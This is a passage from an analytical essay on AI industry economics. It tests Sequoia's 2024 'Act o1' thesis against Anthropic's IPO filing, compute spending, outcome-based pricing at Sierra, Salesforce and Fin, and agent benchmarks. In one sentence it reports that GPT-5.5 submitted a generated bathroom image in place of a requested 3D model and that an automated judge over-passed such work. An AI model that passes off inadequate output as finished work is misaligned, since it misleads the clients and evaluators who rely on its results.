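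Three of the essay's four groups still led at the end of 2026. In November, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, as it reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* and *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. The order changes quickly. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had taken first place three weeks earlier.

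The model market behind the leaders is more open than the essay suggested. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because these are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. The Record covered their report, which cited Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor as examples, in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Three examples cannot show how much of the market these models hold, and the chairs wanted to warn of a security risk. But an application company that can run a Chinese model itself depends less on the American laboratories. That helps Huang and Grady's case for applications but weakens their account of the model market.

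The alliances have loosened. By the end of 2025, Microsoft's partner OpenAI had agreed to buy computing from Amazon, and Amazon's partner Anthropic had agreed to buy it from Google and Microsoft. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). Anthropic may also pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing through 2029, though either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice. SpaceX is therefore one of Anthropic's largest suppliers and also competes with Claude through Grok and Cursor.

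The price of a given level of ability keeps falling, as the ARC-AGI results showed, but the best models remain expensive. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview in 2024 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra two years later.

Huang and Grady allowed that a company could overturn the whole market by getting its AI to improve itself continuously, but in 2024 they had seen "no evidence of this". On 2 November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. So far, no company has pulled away from the others in this way.

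### Inference clouds

Huang and Grady reasoned that if models did more of their work while answering, the industry would move from "massive pre-training clusters" to "inference clouds", which supply more computing for harder tasks. But Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training, and about $2 billion on serving its models. Most of the $5 billion probably went to experiments and unreleased models rather than to the final training runs of released models.

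Anthropic gave firmer numbers in October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company needs before it can sell shares to the American public. It spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) estimates that less than a third of the computing bill went to serving customers and most went to research and development.

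So two years after o1, serving customers had not become the main use of computing at Anthropic. Pre-training may not have been the main use either, because the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning and the work of agents that run experiments are also inference, even though an accountant would record their cost as research. Anthropic's division between research and customers therefore does not show how much computing has moved from pre-training to inference, but it is evidence against the simple view that answering paying users' questions would come to use most of the computing in data centres.

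Anthropic has committed in advance to buying most of its computing, rather than buying it in the flexible way that Huang and Grady imagined. About 70% of the $630 billion in contracts examined in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) cannot be cancelled. Rijo reported that total commitments had reached about $895 billion by November, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic could also buy capacity at short notice, but it said this cost significantly more, and the $5 billion it spent on such capacity in the third quarter was the main reason for an operating loss.

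### Models as an investment

Anthropic's results are the best public test of Huang and Grady's view that models were a poor field for venture capital. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, by Parekh's account of the filing. It then grew much faster:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | –$1.7 billion |
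| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | nearly $10 billion | –$0.6 billion |

Computing cost Anthropic $2.51 for every dollar of revenue at the start of 2025 and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. It then rose to just under 60 cents in the third quarter, based on the spending figure in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI. The third-quarter loss includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

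Early investors in Anthropic have made very large gains on paper. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures led a round in early 2024 that valued the company at about $18 billion. Tully reported an expected valuation of $1.8 to $2 trillion at the share offering, and Parekh reported that some investors were discussing $1.5 to $1.7 trillion. Even at $1.5 trillion, the company's value would have risen about 80-fold, although investors' gains are smaller because Anthropic has issued many new shares since. Venture capital firms look for returns of this kind, but Huang and Grady had advised leaving Anthropic's layer of the industry to others.

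Their worry about the economics still has some force. Anthropic must pay for most of its computing whether or not it needs it, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. More than 80% of current revenue came from models no more than six months old (Azhar, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*), so the company has to keep producing new ones. Growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

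Huang and Grady were also right that part of the money the cloud companies invest returns to them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing power and take a fee when customers buy Claude through their marketplaces. Anthropic has raised about $141 billion, far more than any venture capital firm could supply. But a venture firm can buy a small stake early without funding the whole company.

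Sequoia did not follow the advice itself, as its stakes in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic show. xAI named Sequoia among the investors in its $6 billion round in May 2024. That September, a month before the essay appeared, Sequoia invested in Safe Superintelligence, a new laboratory without a product. It later backed Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models. Sequoia has also shown interest in infrastructure, which Huang and Grady had called a "terrible place" for venture capitalists. Both were among the partners who courted Etched, a start-up that designs AI chips, according to The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders*.

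### A third ingredient

In *2026: This is AGI*, published in January 2026, Huang and Grady expanded their scheme from two ingredients to three. Pre-training supplies knowledge, inference-time compute supplies reasoning, and long-running agents can try something, notice a mistake and try again. Huang and Grady defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and said it had arrived, with coding agents as the first example. They acknowledged that this is an investor's definition and would not settle any philosophical debates.

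METR, a research organization that measures tasks by how long they take a human expert, had found that the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. Huang and Grady extended this trend and predicted that agents would reliably complete a day's work by 2028, a year's by 2034 and a century's by 2037. However, METR's main measure is the length of task that a model completes half the time, which few employers would call reliable. By late 2026 agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the 2028 date may prove too cautious.

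The new essay keeps the division between laboratories and application companies but moves the boundary. Laboratories use reinforcement learning to teach models to stay on course. Application companies design the "harness", the software around a model that makes up for its weaknesses. For example, a harness might carry notes from one session to the next or condense earlier work when the text gets too long. This is close to what the 2024 essay called a cognitive architecture, with less emphasis on trade-specific steps.

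Their own examples only partly fit the argument, which is about independent application companies. They named three products with exceptional harnesses: Factory's Droids, Claude Code and Manus, a general-purpose agent. Anthropic makes Claude Code, and Meta had agreed to buy Manus about two weeks earlier, so only Factory was an independent application company.

By April, the advice to founders had changed as well. In 2024, Grady and Huang had expected application companies to be protected by reasoning that a general model could not contain. At Sequoia's annual conference, described in its *AI Ascent 2026*, Grady instead told companies building on the laboratories' models to look for a lasting advantage by starting from the customer, and to exploit the gap between what models can do and what large companies have put to use.

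## Service-as-a-software: selling finished work

Most cloud business software is software-as-a-service. A company pays a fee per seat, meaning for each employee who uses the program, and its employees do the work. Huang and Grady reversed the phrase to "service-as-a-software" to describe a program that does the work itself, with the customer paying for the finished job.

Other venture capitalists had made the argument earlier in 2024. Foundation Capital's *AI leads a service as software paradigm shift* gave the example of selling tax services performed by an AI accountant instead of selling accounting software. In its account, software customers are responsible for getting the result out of the program, whereas a service company is responsible for delivering it. The firm put the opportunity at $4.6 trillion. The essay appeared around April, about six months before a follow-up of 31 October,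 *A System of Agents brings Service-as-Software to life* (Chen and Gupta, 2024). In August, Rampell (2024) wrote in *Input Coffee, Output Code*, for the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), that software was becoming labour. Huang and Grady mainly added the link to reasoning models.

"Generative AI's Act o1" combines three claims about service-as-a-software: software can do the work, customers will pay by the result, and the market is as large as current spending on services. Any of these could be true without the others.

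### An illustrative contract

Suppose a company receives 10,000 customer enquiries, which its staff can handle at $6 each. It hires a vendor whose AI agent tries every enquiry first, and each attempt costs the vendor $0.20. The company pays the vendor $1 for each enquiry the agent resolves and nothing for the rest, which go to its staff. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the contract works.

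| | Agent resolves 60% | Agent resolves 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's revenue | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| Vendor's costs | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| What the vendor keeps | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Human work no longer needed | $36,000 | $18,000 |

Halving the success rate cuts the vendor's profit by three quarters, because a failed attempt costs it as much as a successful one. Below a 20% success rate, the vendor loses money. If it had charged 60 cents per conversation instead, it would have earned $6,000 at either success rate, and its customer would have paid for the failures.

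In the better case, the agent replaces $36,000 of human work but brings in only $6,000, so the customer saves $30,000. The $36,000 is probably too high, because an agent tends to resolve the easy enquiries, which take staff less time than average.

### The size of the market

Spending on services is mostly pay, so Huang and Grady's comparison of the services market with the cloud's $350 billion compares what workers earn with what software companies earn. a16z's *Vertical SaaS Now with AI Inside* gives American figures for 2022 of $313 billion for software and $10.5 trillion for labour.

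The same article suggests that if software saved a fitness studio the $60,000 cost of one worker, its maker could "easily" capture 10% of the saving. If AI could do every job in America, 10% of spending on labour would be about $1 trillion, more than three times what Americans spent on software. If it could do a tenth of the work, the same share would yield $105 billion, a third of software spending.

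More optimistic estimates assume that vendors can keep their prices high. PitchBook's *SaaS Is Dead, Long Live SaS* (2026) forecasts that yearly revenue will rise from about $1,200 per seat to about $10,000 per automated workflow. Competition makes such prices hard to sustain. *The $4.6T Services-as-Software opportunity* (Garg and Gupta, 2025) counted thousands of new companies in 18 months, each offering an agent to replace some kind of worker. When several vendors can do the same job at similar cost, the price should move towards that cost, regardless of what the worker earned.

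Huang and Grady answered that cheaper work creates more demand. Their example was XBOW, which automates penetration tests. Companies rarely bought these tests when a skilled person had to carry out each one, and often did so only because a rule required it, but a cheap automated test could run continuously. The argument is sound, but demand would have to grow a lot. In the illustrative contract, the vendor charges a sixth of the human cost, so customers would have to buy six times as many resolutions before the vendor earned what the staff had cost. Demand for security tests might grow that much, since companies change their software all the time and each change can introduce a flaw. Demand for resolving customer complaints is less likely to, because no company wants six times as many complaints.

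Evidence on demand from freelance work is mixed. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork from 2021 to early 2026. They found that demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models and shifted towards cheaper freelancers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026), a study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. But AI may not have made those projects cheaper, so the study is weak evidence for or against Huang and Grady's argument.

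### Can agents finish the work?

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 projects that Upwork freelancers had already completed, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, about twice the score of GPT-6 Astra.

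That is very fast progress, but a vendor paid by the result also has to cover its failures. In July the testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. At a pass rate of 15.8%, each accepted project could cost as much as $950. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the freelancers' work had cost $633 on average, with a median of $200. At a pass rate of 41.3% and the same budget, the maximum cost per accepted project drops to about $360. Actual spending was below the maximum, but somebody would also have to check the work before a client saw it. The test leaves out jobs that involve dealing directly with clients, including customer service, so it does not measure what Sierra sells.

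Epoch AI tested the models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best model met 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that newer models still did not meet the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A report that meets two thirds of its brief can save an employee a lot of time, but a customer who pays by the result might owe nothing for it.

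Agents score higher on set professional exercises. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the best agent reached 75.5% on tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. But Brand and Burnham (2026) warn in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores would not mean an agent could take over a whole profession, because such exercises are well defined and self-contained.

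Randomized trials, which are better evidence than benchmarks, have tested AI tools that write medical notes. At the University of Wisconsin, 66 clinicians tried Abridge's product and spent about half an hour less a day on documentation. UCLA ran a larger trial in 2025 with 238 doctors and two competing products. Nabla's reduced the time doctors spent on each note by about 10%, while Microsoft's made no clear difference. The gains are real but modest, and the doctor still has to read, correct and sign every note.

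### How the companies charge

Huang and Grady's model was Sierra. "There is no such thing as 'a seat'," they wrote of it. Six of their examples, leaving out Factory, charge as follows:

| Company | What customers mainly pay for | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra | Resolved conversations and other agreed results | $100 million in November 2025, $150 million in early 2026 |
| XBOW | Penetration tests | – |
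| Harvey | Seats for lawyers | about $190 million at the end of 2025 |
| Glean | Seats, with credits for heavy use | $200 million in December 2025 |
| Abridge | A fee for each clinician | about $117 million under contract in spring 2025 |
| Day.ai | A subscription | – |

The revenue figures come from the companies, except for Abridge's, which The Information reported. XBOW and Day.ai had announced no revenue figures by the end of 2025. The figures are only a rough guide, because all six companies are private and publish no audited accounts, and because annualized revenue is a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a year.

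Only Sierra clearly fits the description. XBOW sells finished work, but customers pay for a test whether or not it finds a serious flaw. Other application companies were growing quickly without selling results. Harvey, Glean and Abridge had roughly five sixths of the revenue in the table at the end of 2025, and they charged much as cloud software companies always have.

Sequoia Capital's essay offers a possible explanation. Huang and Grady noticed that companies often start with a "copilot", which a person supervises, and use that experience to earn the chance to run an unsupervised "autopilot". Sierra can skip the copilot stage more easily because its agent can pass a difficult customer to a human. A lawyer has no similar fallback after filing a brief that cites an invented precedent. Law firms that bill by the hour also have a reason to prefer paying per seat, because it is hard to price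 a finished brief when the firm's own bill depends on how long the brief took.

### Salesforce and the meaning of a result

Salesforce, the largest seller of software for managing customer relationships, launched its Agentforce agents in the same month as the essay and has kept changing how it charges for them. Customers first paid $2 per conversation. Salesforce then introduced credits costing $0.10 per agent action, followed by subscriptions of $125 to $550 per user per month, according to State of AI's *Salesforce AI Ecosystem* (2026), which found that the changes confused buyers. In August 2025, Salesforce added new ways to pay for usage (Fisher, *Salesforce Makes Changes to Its Agentforce Pricing Model (Again!)*, 2025) and raised the prices of two of its main editions (Salesforce, 2025).

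In June 2026, Salesforce adopted Sierra's method for one product, a customer service agent. Customers pay only when the agent resolves the problem alone, and nothing if the person "asks for a human or walks away unhappy", as quoted in Martin's *Huge Agentforce Pricing Shift*. CXM's *Salesforce Unveils Help Agent With Outcome-Based Pricing* notes that the older pricing options stayed on sale. In August, The Information reported that Salesforce was also offering contracts tied to what customers gain from its agents. It was still adding pricing models at its conference in September, according to LeMagIT's *Dreamforce 2026* (2026).

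Salesforce, the company most associated with per-seat pricing, now sells results alongside seats. Marc Benioff, its chief executive, said in August that "we're still trapped in some ways in old per user pricing models". A survey of 830 buyers in Futurum Group's *Salesforce’s Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?* found 18.7% using outcome-based pricing and 17.1% paying per user. Neither was the norm in this survey, which counted companies rather than the money they spend.

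Part of the difficulty is again the verifier problem, since it is hard to tell when an agent has resolved a complaint. Intercom, which began charging 99 cents per resolution in 2023, counted a case as resolved if the customer said so or left without asking for more help, which would include customers who had given up. Salesforce's promise not to charge for unhappy customers is fairer, but someone has to identify them. Using another model to do it would be risky. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge on the Remote Labor Index, it passed GPT-5.5's work on 17.9% of projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. For one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of the 3D model the client needed.

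Contracts tied to a customer's gains raise the harder problem of determining what caused them. *Salesforce’s Outcome-Based Pricing* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes an agent that tries to win back merchants who have stopped using a large online platform, handling 1,500 exchanges with them a day. Salesforce was discussing a results-based contract with the platform. Suppose that 10% of the merchants return after hearing from the agent, but 8% would have returned anyway. The agent then caused only a fifth of the returns, so a contract that pays for every return would pay for five times as many as the agent caused. The platform could measure the agent's effect by not contacting a random group of merchants, though it would lose some business from that group. Wilkinson advises buyers to settle baselines, exclusions and attribution rules before they sign.

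### Token prices and margins

Huang and Grady expected the cost of these services to fall "in line with the plummeting cost of inference". Token prices have fallen, sometimes even for the best models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists $40 per million output tokens, down from the previous version's price. But a vendor pays for all the tokens a job takes, so if the price per token falls by 90% while an agent uses 20 times as many, the job costs twice as much.

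The Remote Labor Index originally limited spending to $30 per project. In 2026 the limit rose to $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which cost more per token. The testers had also added a second agent that criticizes the first one's work and sends it back for revision, which improved the results but uses more tokens. Customers who want the best available work may therefore not pay less for it, though work of last year's quality should become much cheaper. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that for many tasks it is already not worth paying for Fable 5.2.

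Application companies' margins reflect these costs. Cloud software companies typically keep 70% to 80% of revenue after the direct costs of providing the product. In 2025 the venture firm Bessemer reported margins of about 25% for the fastest-growing AI start-ups it studied and about 60% for a steadier group. In the illustrative contract above, the vendor's margin is 33% when the agent resolves 30% of enquiries and 67% when it resolves 60%. Halving costs at the 30% rate would also raise the margin to 67%. A more expensive model can therefore pay for itself under outcome-based pricing if it fails much less often.

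### The established software companies

Investors came to share the essay's doubt about older software companies. In early February 2026 Anthropic released add-ons that let Claude Cowork handle legal and other office work, and software shares dropped. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, lost more than a tenth of its value in a day. Software shares recovered part of their losses later in the year.

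Their sales held up better than their shares. Salesforce's revenue grew by 11% in the quarter it reported in August, to $11.35 billion, partly because it had bought the data company Informatica. Agentforce had reached $1.5 billion in annualized revenue, about ten times Sierra's figure from early in the year. That was only about 3% of Salesforce's total, and not all of it came from selling work. An August 2026 article on Webull explains that Salesforce earns money from agents partly by moving customers to more expensive seats that include unlimited agent use. Seven of its ten largest deals in the latest quarter also added seats. Huang and Grady said in 2024 that some customers were already leaving for products like Day.ai, but any who left were too few to show in Salesforce's results.

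In June 2026, however, Salesforce agreed to buy Fin, formerly Intercom, for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026), and it completed the purchase in September. According to Salesforce (2026), Fin had more than 30,000 customers, and its agent, which runs on models Fin trained itself, resolved 76% of enquiries on average. Salesforce's own help agent had resolved 64%, but for different customers with different problems, so the figures don't show which agent is better.

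The purchase supports Huang and Grady's view that the engineering is harder than it looks, since Salesforce had the customers, the data and access to the same models and still paid billions for another company's agent. But it counts against their comparison with the move to the cloud. Intercom, a cloud software company founded in 2011, had rebuilt its business around an agent that it charged for by result. Salesforce could then buy that agent, which suggests that an established company with enough money does not have to make the change first.
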